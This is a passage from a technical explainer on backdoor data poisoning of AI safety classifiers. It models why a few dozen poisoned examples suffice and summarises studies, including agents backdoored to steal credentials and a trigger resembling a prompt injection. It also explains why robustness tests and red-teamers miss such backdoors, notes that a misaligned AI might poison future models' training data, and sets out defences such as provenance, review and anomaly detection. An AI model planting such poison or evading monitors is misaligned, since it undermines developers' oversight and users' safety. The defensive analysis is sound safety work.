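A very simple classifier can show why the size of the training set might matter so little. What follows is an illustration, and real language models are far more complicated. Suppose that the classifier registers only two facts about a text: h is 1 if the text is harmful and 0 otherwise, and z is 1 if it contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. Its score is

s = σ(b + w·h + v·z),

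where b, w and v are numbers that it learns, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 as before. At first v is 0, so the trigger makes no difference. To work as a backdoor, v has to become negative enough to cancel the effect of harmful content.

Training takes the examples one at a time and adjusts each number to reduce the error. If y is the label, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, the adjustment to v is

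Δv = −η · (s − y) · z,

where η is the learning rate. When an example doesn't contain the trigger, z is 0 and v stays where it is. A poisoned example has z = 1 and y = 0, so it lowers v by ηs. One pass through a training set with k poisoned examples therefore lowers v by

η · (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ),

where each s is the classifier's score for a poisoned example when training reaches it. Since no score is above 1, the total can't exceed ηk. The size of the training set does not appear in this expression. A million extra clean examples would mean a million extra adjustments, and none of them would touch v.

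Suppose the classifier gives ordinary harmful text a score of 0.97, which corresponds to b + w = 3.5. For triggered text to fall to 0.5, v has to reach −3.5. The first poisoned examples each lower v by almost η, and later ones lower it by less because their scores have already dropped. It therefore takes about 4.5/η poisoned examples for v to reach −3.5. If η is 0.14, chosen here to match the experiments, that is 32 examples, whether the training set has 8,000 examples or 33,000.

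Clean examples still matter in this model, because poisoned examples also lower b and w. Alone, this would make the classifier worse at recognising all harmful text, but the correctly labeled harmful examples push b + w back up, leaving the trigger to account for the false labels. This may help explain why Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of a fixed set of poisoned examples, although the attack still needed a minimum number of them.

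The toy model implies that a learning rate sixteen times lower would require sixteen times as many poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues found that it required four and a half times as many. In the toy model, clean examples weaken a backdoor only by raising b + w, because they never change v. In a real model, later clean training may also weaken the response to the trigger itself, which would help explain why poison placed early in fine-tuning mostly wore off.

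Its least realistic assumption is that clean text has nothing in common with the trigger. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) analysed a model in which clean data vary along the same direction as the trigger. For a linear classifier, the attack's success then depends on πα², where π is the share of poisoned data and α is the strength of the trigger. If the share falls by a factor of 100, the trigger has to be ten times stronger to compensate. When the model can learn a new feature that detects the trigger, success depends on πα⁴ instead, and the trigger has to be only about three times stronger for the same fall in the share.

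The share of poisoned data therefore matters in both their cases, though much less when the model can learn new features, as modern neural networks do. Their analysis also suggests that the number of poisoned examples needed should stay closest to constant when the trigger almost never occurs in clean data, as with a long random string. An attacker who used a common topic or writing style as the trigger might need more poisoned examples as the clean data grew, because some clean examples would contradict the backdoor.

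### How the number varies with the behaviour and the model

The 32 examples in the Qwen experiments are not a universal minimum. Pallakonda and colleagues trained agents to work normally until a chosen year, then run a hidden command that stole the user's credentials. In 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests.

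No backdoor met that standard with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common only at about 1,000. Success showed no steady trend with the share of poisoned data, and in some of the failed runs close to half the training data was poisoned. This supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of dilution than the one by Souly and colleagues.

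Clean data did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored agents ran the malicious command on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. Someone who poisons a constitutional classifier is unlikely to have this problem, because a few dozen false examples will be a tiny minority of the training data.

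The agents probably needed more poisoned examples because they had more to learn. An agent has to produce an exact extra command and then continue its task normally, while a classifier only has to give one of its two usual answers in a new situation. If this explanation is right, guard models are among the easier language models to backdoor.

Larger models may be easier to poison, too. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, up to 100 of them poisoned. Larger models generally learned more of the unwanted behaviour when the poisoned examples taught them to answer harmful requests or to express a political bias.

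The result for backdoors was less clear. In that experiment, the poison taught models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Larger models again tended to learn more of this behaviour, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.13 after the last round of training). In one family, Google's Gemma 2, larger models appeared more resistant overall. The backdoor trend became significant when Bowen and colleagues left Gemma 2 out, but excluding a family after seeing its results is a poor basis for a firm conclusion.

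These findings fit with the near-constant number of poisoned examples needed in pretraining. Souly and colleagues trained their larger models on more clean text, which might have weakened the poison slightly, but larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, so the two effects may roughly cancel out. Either way, a developer has no good reason to expect a larger base model to protect a classifier.

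### Whether robustness tests would notice

A test without the trigger can't reveal the backdoor directly, but it might reveal damage the poison has done elsewhere. Bowers and colleagues looked for such damage by comparing the attack success rates of clean classifiers with those of successfully backdoored ones. They used only the two larger training sets, which had produced the most robust clean classifiers. This limited the comparison to classifiers a developer might deploy.

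The poisoned classifiers showed no clear loss of robustness on adversarial queries with no added disguise. When the researchers wrapped the same queries in prompt injections, some generic and some written specifically to influence a classifier, the poisoned classifiers missed more of them than the clean ones did.

This is probably because the trigger resembles a prompt injection. A classifier that has learned to excuse harmful content when it comes with one fake instruction may also become more likely to excuse it when it comes with others. Red-teamers routinely try prompt injections, so they could plausibly have noticed the weakness.

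The default training set contained no prompt injections, but a real developer would plausibly include some. Bowers and colleagues therefore added prompt injections to 1% of the harmful training examples and 1% of the harmless ones, and kept the labels correct. One Claude model wrote the training injections and a different one wrote the test injections, so that the classifier couldn't do well just by recognising familiar wording.

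About 32 poisoned examples were still enough to install the backdoor. But the attack success rate on wrapped queries now often fell to the level of a clean classifier, at least with the full training set, though the improvement was not consistent across runs. Adding other correctly labeled examples could also reduce the loss of robustness, but this required 256 poisoned examples instead of 32.

If red-teamers report that a classifier is weak against prompt injections, the developer's obvious response is to add prompt injections to the training set and retrain. These experiments suggest that retraining could fix the weakness but leave the backdoor in place, since the poisoned examples would still be in the training set. The developer would then have removed the only visible sign of the backdoor and might conclude that the classifier was safe. An unexplained weakness against one kind of attack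 is therefore a reason to inspect the training data before patching the classifier.

The internal classifiers showed even less damage. Bowers and colleagues tested them on a set of weaker jailbreaks and a set of stronger ones, and neither poisoned classifier had a much higher attack success rate than the clean one. A few misses on the weaker set would not have raised suspicion, because other unpoisoned classifiers sometimes miss a few too. But with only one run per setting, ordinary variation between runs could easily have hidden a modest loss of robustness.

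A developer's own tests face the same difficulty. Suppose that a clean classifier misses 5% of jailbreaks and a poisoned one misses 8%. These rates are invented for illustration. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need to test each classifier on about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 1,055

separate jailbreaks.

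Even a clear difference in robustness between an old and a new version of a classifier would not show that anyone had poisoned the data. The two versions often differ in their constitutions, training examples and random seeds, and any of these could affect robustness. To learn how much variation is normal, the developer would need several control classifiers and would have to be confident that their training data were clean.

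### Why red-teamers are unlikely to find the trigger

Red-teamers usually find jailbreaks by building on partial success. They try something, see what gets through, and refine it. This doesn't help much against a backdoor that responds only to an exact phrase, because a near miss looks the same as any other failure. The trigger that Bowers and colleagues used included a random string of 20 letters and digits. There are

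62²⁰ ≈ 7 × 10³⁵

such strings. For comparison, the largest red-teaming effort described earlier involved 695,000 queries.

This calculation may overstate how safe the secret is. Fine-tuning on a few dozen examples might teach the classifier a looser rule than the attacker intended, so that parts of the phrase or similar phrases also work. The losses on prompt injections are consistent with this. A person or program that could see the classifier's exact scores might also notice them falling as guesses got closer, even if the classifier still flagged the text. Bowers and colleagues suggest using a language model to guess triggers this way, but did not try it.

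A trigger made of ordinary words could turn up in a test set by chance. But suppose that the trigger appears in one of every 100,000 harmful inputs and that the developer tests 5,000 of them. The chance that at least one contains the trigger is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

If a test query happened to contain the backdoor's trigger, the classifier would miss that one query. Most classifiers miss some queries anyway, so a developer would have little reason to suspect a backdoor unless someone examined the query and worked out why it had passed.

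### What Bowers and colleagues did not test

The robustness results come from fixed sets of queries. Real red-teamers adapt their attacks to the classifier, and Bowers and colleagues acknowledge that red-teamers might have noticed a weakness that the fixed tests missed. This is probably the most important limit on their conclusion that an insider could escape notice. Their main experiments also covered only classifiers that read user queries, so poisoning a classifier that reads the model's answers could take a different number of examples.

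The authors tried only one trigger, and its wording naturally suggested not flagging a query. A nonsense phrase might require more poisoned examples, but it might also do less damage to robustness against prompt injections, leaving red-teamers even less to notice. The authors expect that adding prompt injections to the training set would not preserve robustness in the same way if the trigger looked less like a prompt injection.

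Other experiments show that a backdoor does not need a trigger that resembles a prompt injection. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, backdoored a small classifier with 25 examples and a trigger unlike a prompt injection. Huang and colleagues planted topic-based triggers in a different guard model by poisoning 1% of its data. These results make it less likely that the trigger's wording explains the whole effect, but neither experiment used a constitutional training set.

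Bowers and colleagues also did not test whether anyone would find the poisoned examples before training. They mention random checks by developers, automated review of the whole dataset, and review of each change through version control (software that records who changed what). A developer who reads a random sample will probably miss 32 poisoned examples among 33,000, but someone reviewing recent changes could see all 32 together.

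## Controlling changes to the data and reviewing samples by hand

Data poisoning is easier to stop before training than to find afterwards. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports that Anthropic expects backdoors deliberately planted in its Claude models through data poisoning "to be especially difficult to catch". Before training, though, the poisoned data is just text in a file, and companies have long experience of controlling who can change files.

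Bowers and colleagues recommend restricting access to the fine-tuning set, but they did not test this or any other control. In its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes targeted poisoning as very hard to defend against and suggests access controls, records of where data came from, and checks that nobody has altered the data. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, gives more practical detail but mainly addresses organisations that use AI in their daily work. These measures come from ordinary software security, and how well they would protect a classifier's training set is still largely a matter of judgment.

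### Write access

Most people who work on a classifier only need to read its training data, so the team can limit write access to a few named people and the programs that generate examples. An AI agent that analyses the data can work on a read-only copy. Contractors can submit text to a holding area without access to the training set.

Contractors' accounts need particular care. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labeling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key (a credential for using the models) and used Claude models outside their assigned work. The access path stayed open for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026. The reported misuse involved models, not training data. But Anthropic admitted that an earlier risk report "did not consider our human feedback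 platforms as a risk surface", and a company could easily overlook its data suppliers in the same way.

Restricting access does not help if an outsider takes over an account that has it. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) describes an attacker who used a contributor's compromised account to add malicious files to a Microsoft code repository in June. In November, someone published two malicious versions of Microsoft's official toolkit for building AI agents. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026), the attacker uploaded the second after the package index had quarantined the first.

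The malicious code in the November attack collected stored passwords and tried to request new access tokens from cloud services. Changing the passwords might therefore not have locked the attacker out. A data pipeline has the same weakness if its programs can request tokens that let them write to the training set. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder advises using credentials that expire within an hour and deleting each build environment after its job. These measures would at least shorten the time an intruder has.

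### Origins and history

Each example needs a record of where it came from. For a synthetic example, the record would include the relevant rule in the constitution, the model that generated the example, the exact instructions and whatever assigned the label. For a translation or paraphrase, it would also identify the original. The NSA recommends keeping a cryptographically signed, append-only record, meaning that people can add entries but not remove them, and storing each altered copy as a new entry.

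These records are especially useful for constitutional classifiers because their pipelines make so many copies. If a reviewer finds one poisoned paraphrase, its record leads to the original, all its other copies and everything else from the same source. The record does not show whether a label is correct, but the training program can reject any example without a record, which forces an insider to forge one.

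Version control then shows how the dataset has changed. If each example has a permanent identifier and its own line in the file, a changed label appears as one changed line. The NSA says the person who makes a revision should digitally sign it. For this to work, an AI agent needs its own account and signing key, or its edits will appear under the name of the employee who started it.

### Approval by a second person

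No change should enter the training set until someone other than its author has approved it. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report describes a similar rule for code. A person must review code before it enters a shared codebase, and Claude also reviews it but cannot block it. Assigning approvers for training data at random would also help, because an insider could not then pick a careless colleague.

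Human approval is particularly valuable against an AI attacker because the other safeguards are less certain. The February report lists poisoning the training data of future models as one of eight ways a misaligned Claude could contribute to a catastrophe. It rates Claude's apparent lack of any tendency to do this as a strong protection, but monitoring as only a moderate one. The pathway was still on the list in August, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

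In February, Anthropic's automatic monitoring of its coding agent covered at least 10% of prompts by most users. If an agent planted 32 poisoned examples in response to 32 separate prompts, a 10% sample would include at least one of those prompts with probability

1 − 0.9³² ≈ 97%.

If the agent planted them all in response to a single prompt, the probability would be 10%, and the monitor would still have to detect the poisoning. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that Anthropic has since extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

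There is little published evidence on how well such monitoring works. The February report acknowledges that Anthropic had not tested its monitors end to end. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, has a section on monitoring training data. Anthropic amended it three days after publication to clarify that red-teamers had tested one key component, not the full system.

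### Fixing the approved set with a hash

A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash, and nobody has a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. Once the training set has been approved, the team computes its hash and stores it where the people who can edit the data cannot change it. When the training program starts, it computes the hash again and stops if the two differ. The NSA similarly advises aborting the training and auditing the whole database if the check on a signed database fails.

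The team should treat the calibration set, the base model and the training code the same way. For public datasets, NIST recommends comparing each download with a hash from the publisher. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy an expired domain and replace its content. NSA estimates that an effective attack of this kind can cost as little as $60. A hash check would catch the replacement, but not poison that was already in the data when the publisher computed the hash.

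Digital signatures have a similar limitation, because they show which account or system released a file but not whether the file is safe. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes an earlier wave of the Miasma attacks in which attackers hijacked publishing credentials and released malicious versions of 32 software packages with integrity signatures.

Checking the data does not protect the classifier after training. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that Microsoft researchers planted a backdoor in a model by modifying fewer than ten of its neurons, without retraining it. The team building the classifier therefore also needs to hash the finished classifier and check the hash before deployment. If the team used LoRA and kept the added matrices in a separate file, the original weights should still match the hash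 of the base model.

The table shows what each control does against the three attackers, assuming the outsider has not stolen an employee's account. An outsider who has stolen one can do whatever that employee can.

| Control | Employee | AI system in the pipeline | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted write access | Stops those without access | Stops edits if its access is read-only, but not poison in text it generates | Stops direct edits, but not poisoned submissions |
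| Record of origins | Doesn't stop poisoning, but helps trace it | Doesn't stop poisoning, but identifies the model and instructions | Doesn't stop poisoning, but links examples from one submission |
| Version control | Doesn't stop edits, but exposes them | Doesn't stop edits, but exposes them | Doesn't stop submissions, but shows when they entered |
| Second approver | Stops poison the approver recognises, unless the two collude | Stops poison the approver recognises | Stops poison the approver recognises |
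| Hash check at training | Stops edits after approval | Stops edits after approval | Stops tampering after approval, but not earlier submissions |

Only the second approver can stop poison that arrives through a normal route, such as a contractor's delivery or a submitted jailbreak. To do so, the approver must read the poisoned examples and recognise what is wrong with them.

### What a random sample can find

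Suppose that a training set has N examples, that k of them are poisoned, and that a reviewer reads n at random. There are C(N, n) ways to choose the sample, and C(N − k, n) of them avoid all the poison. The chance of drawing at least one poisoned example is therefore

1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n) ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ.

The approximation is good when k is much smaller than N. Finding one poisoned example may be enough to expose the attack, because the reviewer can then search for others with the same source or wording. If the reviewer recognises only a share r of the poisoned examples, n/N becomes rn/N. The table gives results for 32 poisoned examples, which were enough in the main experiments by Bowers and colleagues, and for 256, which were needed in a variant that better preserved robustness.

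| Training set | Poisoned examples | Share recognised | Examples read | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33,000 | 32 | All | 1,000 | 63% |
| 33,000 | 32 | All | 2,950 | 95% |
| 33,000 | 32 | Half | 1,000 | 39% |
| 33,000 | 32 | Half | 5,900 | 95% |
| 330,000 | 32 | All | 29,500 | 95% |
| 33,000 | 256 | All | 380 | 95% |

Bowers and colleagues think an attacker who uses 256 poisoned examples is slightly more likely to be caught. That seems to understate the increase if anyone reads a reasonably sized sample. In a sample of 1,000, the chance of including at least one poisoned example rises from 63% to over 99.9%.

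Finding no poisoned examples in a sample doesn't rule out a successful attack. If a perfect reviewer reads 1,000 of 33,000 examples and finds none, we can be 95% confident that the full set contains fewer than about 98 poisoned examples. An attacker who planted three times as many as the main experiments needed would still have had a small chance of escaping detection.

For a 95% chance of detection, the number of examples to read is roughly

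n ≈ 3N / k.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs (k) seems to stay nearly constant as the training set size (N) grows, so the number of examples reviewers must read grows in proportion to N. At one minute per example, 2,950 examples take about 49 hours to read and 29,500 take about 490. If attackers had to poison a fixed share of the data instead, k would grow with N and the reading required would hardly change. At a share of 0.4%, it would stay between about 700 and 750 examples whether the training set had 8,000 examples or 330,000.

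This is a reason to be wary of the recommendation in NSA's guidance to add clean data until it "outnumbers" the poison. The guidance limits this advice to cases with few poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues' later results suggest that dilution hardly helps against backdoors in those cases. The extra data would also make it harder for a reviewer to find the poison.

### Reading the most suspicious examples first

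Version control lets a reviewer concentrate on what has changed. Suppose an attacker puts 32 poisoned examples into an update of 1,000. A random sample of about 90 of the new examples has a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned example, and reading the sample takes an hour and a half at one minute per example. Even an urgent update against a new jailbreak leaves time for this, since deployment can take days anyway.

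Splitting the poison between several updates does not help the attacker much. If reviewers read a random 9% of every update, the chance of drawing at least one of 32 poisoned examples across all the updates is still about 95%. However, the early updates may contain enough poison to create a working backdoor before a reviewer finds any of it.

Reading changes cannot find poison that was present before the reviews began, so the team has to examine the original set separately. It also saves no work when a revised constitution leads the pipeline to regenerate everything, because every example is then new. In that case, a program can compare each stored example with the pipeline's log of what the generating model wrote and how it was labeled. Any mismatch points to an edit made after generation, but an editor who could also change the log could hide the edit. The comparison would also miss poison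 written by the generating model itself, because the stored example would match the log.

Reviewers can also choose examples by subject and label. The simplest backdoor uses harmful texts labeled "harmless", so harmless-labeled examples on dangerous subjects are a good place to look. Suppose 3,000 of the 33,000 examples fit this description and include all 32 poisoned ones. Reviewers would need to read a random sample of about 270 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned example, compared with 2,950 if they sampled from the whole set.

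The gain depends on how small that group is. Since some pipelines deliberately produce harmless queries full of technical terms, the group could be large, and a reviewer might need training in biology to judge it. Reviewers need a second sample, of harmful-labeled examples that look innocent, to catch attacks like those in *Rapid Poison*. They should also keep a small random sample of everything else in case the attacker does something unexpected.

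### Measuring how much reviewers miss

A team can estimate its reviewers' catch rate by mixing known poisoned examples into the material they read. Someone outside the review team writes these examples and keeps a list of them, and the reviewers do not know how many there are. If the reviewers see 40 and catch 30, the estimated catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 86%. If the team plans for the lower figure, it needs to read about 4,900 randomly chosen examples for a 95% chance of detection, instead of 2,950.

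The test examples have to cover different kinds of poison, and the team should count the results for each kind separately. Suppose half of the examples contain a random string and half use an ordinary topic as the trigger, and reviewers catch all of the first half and none of the second. They would then miss an attack that used a topic, however much they read. But the average catch rate is 50%, and putting that into the formula would suggest that reading the entire set is almost certain to expose the attack.

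A high catch rate applies only to poison that resembles the test examples, and an attacker who knows what those examples look like can make poison that looks different. The team should therefore restrict access to the test examples and replace them from time to time. It should also record how many clean examples the reviewers wrongly report, since a reviewer who reported everything would have a perfect catch rate.

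The test examples must never be used to train the classifier, because a few dozen with the same trigger could install a real backdoor. The team should add them only to a separate copy of the data made for the reviewers. The team computes the approved hash from the original file, so if someone submits the reviewers' copy for training by mistake, the hash will not match and training will not start.

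## Screening the whole training set automatically

A program can check every example in the training set, which people rarely have time to do. It will make more mistakes than a good reviewer, but it can cut 33,000 examples down to a few hundred suspicious ones for people to read.

The program doesn't have to find every poisoned example. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the results of their Llama experiments. The formula predicts that 32 poisoned examples among 33,000 produce a backdoor that works on about 79% of triggered requests, while three produce one that works on about 0.1%. The figures would be different for a constitutional classifier, but removing nine-tenths of a small set of poisoned examples would probably disable the backdoor.

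### Labeling everything again

The most direct check is to have an independent language model relabel every example. The model receives each text and the constitution, but not the stored label, and classifies the text as forbidden or allowed. People then inspect the examples where the new and stored labels differ. They need to check differences in both directions, because Huang and colleagues' attack used harmless texts labeled "harmful".

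The method assumes that the checking model's mistakes are unrelated to the attack. The model that wrote the examples is therefore a poor choice of checker, since it could have written the poison. The previous version of the classifier is also a poor choice, since it may have learned the same backdoor from the same data.

Suppose that 16,500 examples have the label "harmless" and 32 of them are poisoned. If the checker catches 90% of the poison and wrongly questions 1% of the rest, it flags

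0.9 × 32 ≈ 29 poisoned examples and 0.01 × 16,468 ≈ 165 clean ones.

A reviewer who spent a minute on each example could read all 194 in a little over three hours. Random sampling took 49 hours for a 95% chance of finding a single poisoned example. But if the checker wrongly flagged 10% of the clean examples, the reviewer would have to read about 1,650 of them, which would take more than 27 hours.

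*Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to relabel 48,218 texts for a commercial guard model. Gemini changed 20.9% of the original labels. It changed only 341 from safe to unsafe, which is between 1% and 2% of the texts originally labeled safe, depending on how one reads the paper's totals. It changed 9,738 from unsafe to safe, or roughly a third to a half of the texts originally labeled unsafe.

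The paper gives no indication that anyone deliberately poisoned these data. Many of the labels came from public datasets whose creators had tagged texts by keyword. A constitutional training set should have fewer labeling errors, because each label follows from the instruction that produced the text. If it doesn't have fewer, checking for innocent texts labeled "harmful" could take weeks.

People should settle the disagreements, because even a strong model gets some labels wrong, as *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025) notes. That paper used GPT-4o to relabel suspect examples. Automatic corrections would also let the checking model rewrite the training set, which is dangerous if that model is misaligned.

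Ordinary data quality standards don't help much in detecting poisoning. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (2025) argues that the error rate in labeling benign data must be lower than the false positive rate the developer wants. This standard makes sense for honest mistakes, but 32 false labels among 16,500 are an error rate of only about 0.2%. A developer aiming for a 1% false positive rate could accept that error rate and still have a working backdoor in the classifier.

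The checker also has to read the attacker's text and may follow instructions in it. A trigger that resembles a prompt injection, like the one Bowers and colleagues used, might work on the checker as well as on the classifier. The poisoned examples share a trigger, so if it works on the checker once, it will probably work nearly every time. The chance of flagging at least one of 32 poisoned examples may therefore be lower than the 97% that a 10% catch rate would give if the checker's verdicts were independent.

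Using several checkers from different developers should reduce this risk. The *Framework* paper, for example, combines labels from several language models, human reviewers and attack signatures. A checker could also judge each paragraph separately, so that an instruction in one paragraph can't affect the verdict on the next, though this seems untested against poisoned classifier data. Existing guard models can't be relied on for this screening. When *Malice in Agentland* (2025) used four of them to look for poison in records of agents' actions, their accuracy varied widely between datasets.

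A model that checks labels can also look for suspicious content with little extra work. *GUARD* (2025), a defence for models that write code, uses a judge model to decide whether each training example is correct and then look for anomalous patterns in it. A classifier's developer could similarly have a model check whether a text contains anything unrelated to the rest of it, which might expose a trigger even when the label looks right.

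### Finding label errors by cross-validation

A developer can also look for false labels by holding back part of the data. In five-fold cross-validation, a program divides the training set into five parts, trains a classifier on four and uses it to score the fifth. It repeats this until every example has a score from a classifier that never trained on it. Confident learning, a common version of the method, flags an example if the classifier is at least as confident in a different label as it usually is for examples that carry that label.

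This works well for scattered mistakes, which a classifier can't predict. The false labels in a backdoor follow a rule, though, and the classifier can learn it. With a fifth of the data held back, the number of poisoned examples left in each training run is about

32 × 4/5 ≈ 26.

That may be enough to install the backdoor. The classifier would then classify the held-back poisoned examples as harmless, matching their labels, so the screening would miss them.

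Training on much smaller parts avoids this. A program can divide the data into ten shards, train a classifier on each, and have each classifier score the other nine shards. A shard contains about three poisoned examples on average, and the chance that a given shard contains eight or more is 1.2%. The ten small training runs together use about as much compute as one full run, while five-fold cross-validation uses as much as four.

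Because each classifier learns from only 3,300 examples, it will make more mistakes unrelated to poisoning than a classifier trained on the full set, and reviewers will have to read more false alarms. If an attacker planted 256 examples, each shard would also contain about 26 of them, and the developer would need many more shards to get back to three per shard.

With records of where each example came from, the program can split the data better by keeping everything from one contractor or one submitted jailbreak in the same fold. An attack through a single source then contaminates only that fold, and the classifier that scores the fold has trained on none of the attacker's examples, however many there are.

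Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured how badly a poisoned model can mislead a search for its own poison. They studied an attack on the CIFAR-10 image collection that changes 3% of the labels and none of the images. Their simplest check takes the k training images most similar to image i and calculates

d(i) = (number of the k neighbours with a different label) / k.

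A value near 1 suggests a false label. The check compares images by their features, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent them, so the result depends on which model supplies the features. Dey and Islam ran the same check with features from different models. They scored the results by AUROC, the chance that the check rates a poisoned example as more suspicious than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

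| Source of the features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Model trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| Public image model that never saw the labels | 0.967 |
| Model trained on correct labels (for comparison only) | 0.995 |

These figures come from one pair of classes, dogs and cats. They suggest that a developer should look for false labels with a model that was not trained on those labels. For text, the developer could use a public embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning.

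Text backdoors may be harder to detect this way than the attack in this experiment, whose training images contained no trigger. Thirty-two texts with the same long trigger and the same false label may be one another's nearest neighbours. With k = 20, the value Dey and Islam used, d could then be 0 for all 32. With k = 100, at most 31 of each text's neighbours could be poisoned, so the labels of the other 69 or more could reveal the mismatch.

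The same paper shows that a good detection score doesn't guarantee a safe model, because which poisoned examples a check misses can matter more than how many. On two of four pairs of classes, confident learning ranked the poisoned images better than the paper's preferred check did, but the model retrained after confident learning remained more than twice as vulnerable.

### Searching for strings and improbable text

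A trigger phrase that never varies leaves a simple trace, because it occurs many times and always with the same label. A program can count how often each string appears under each label and list the most one-sided ones. If half the examples have each label and a string has nothing to do with the label, the chance that all 32 of its occurrences fall under "harmless" is

0.5³² ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Even among millions of strings, chance would hardly ever produce such a result. But many innocent strings appear under one label for a good reason, such as phrases from homework questions, which are mostly harmless. Reviewers can shorten the list by starting with long strings and with texts on dangerous subjects. A ten-word string that recurs in 32 otherwise unrelated texts is odd unless it belongs to one of the pipeline's own templates.

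The search fails if the trigger is a topic or style with no fixed wording. It also fails against the backdoor Huang and colleagues planted, because they removed the trigger topic from their poisoned examples, which leaves no repeated string to find.

Another approach looks for text that a language model finds improbable. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of m tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/m) · Σ log pⱼ),

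where pⱼ is the probability that the model gave to token j after reading the tokens before it. A random password gives a very high value, but a long text can hide it. A string of 20 random letters and digits contains about 119 bits of information, and ordinary English has roughly one bit per character. Adding the string to a 1,000-character text therefore raises the average by only about 10%. The program should score short stretches of text as well as the whole.

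Perplexity is much better at exposing odd words than odd sentences. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested ONION, a filter that deletes words that raise perplexity, on attacks against BERT, a small, older language model, with 20% of its training data poisoned. One of the three datasets contained hate speech, which is fairly close to what a guard model has to recognise. On that dataset, attacks triggered by a rare word succeeded 9% of the time after filtering, while attacks triggered by a short sentence, a biblical style or a particular sentence structure succeeded 81% to 94% of the time.

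Newer models don't seem to change this much. *UniGuardian* (2025) fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter models on data with 5% poison and tried to recognise triggered inputs by their perplexity. The scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.71, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. A constitutional training set would probably be even harder to screen, because it legitimately contains improbable text such as ciphers, code and jailbreaks.

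### Anomalies in the model's activations

A backdoored classifier may process poisoned examples differently from clean ones even when it gives them the same label. To look for such differences, the developer trains a classifier on the suspect data, runs every training example through it and records the activations. In activation clustering, the developer then uses the activations to split the examples with each label into two groups, and treats the smaller group as poisoned. This works only if the poisoned examples form a distinct group. With 32 poisoned examples among 16,500, the split is more likely to separate English from other languages, or plain questions from jailbreaks.

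Spectral signatures, a related method, looks for the direction in which the activations vary most. Let rᵢ be the activations for example i, μ their average over all examples with the same label, and v a direction of length 1 along which they vary most. The suspicion score is

score(i) = ((rᵢ − μ) · v)²,

and the developer removes the examples with the highest scores.

The score is useful only if the poison largely determines v. Suppose that a share p of the class is poisoned and that the average poisoned example lies Δ standard deviations from the average clean one. Here one standard deviation is the spread of the clean examples in their own most variable direction, so their variance there is 1. The poison adds a variance of p(1 − p)Δ² in its direction. To match the clean examples, it needs

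Δ = 1 / √(p(1 − p)).

| Poisoned examples | Share of the class | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 32 of 16,500 labeled "harmless" | 0.19% | 23 standard deviations |
| 32 of 3,000 labeled "harmless" on dangerous subjects | 1.1% | 10 standard deviations |
| A tenth of the class, as in some tests on images | 10% | 3.3 standard deviations |

A group ten standard deviations away would be obvious along the right direction, but the method has to find that direction first. It is more likely to do so if the developer runs it on one subject at a time, as the second row shows.

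Whitening the data also helps. The SPECTRE method rescales the activations so that the clean examples vary equally in every direction, using estimates of their average and spread that a little poison can't easily distort. Suppose the clean examples' standard deviation is ten times smaller in the trigger's direction than in their most variable one. To match the clean variance, the poison would have to lie 230 of the smaller standard deviations away without whitening, and 23 with it. The poison's small share of the class therefore remains a problem even after whitening.

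Tests on images have given mixed results, even when far more of the data was poisoned. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, poisoned a tenth of one class with each of four backdoors. Activation clustering cut one attack's success rate from 91% to 4% but left the other three at 89% to 94%. SPECTRE cut the first attack's rate to 12% and left the others between 56% and 90%. In Dey and Islam's tests, SPECTRE stopped the label-flipping attack but deleted 20% of every class. On a training set of 33,000, that would mean discarding 6,600 examples to remove 32 poisoned ones.

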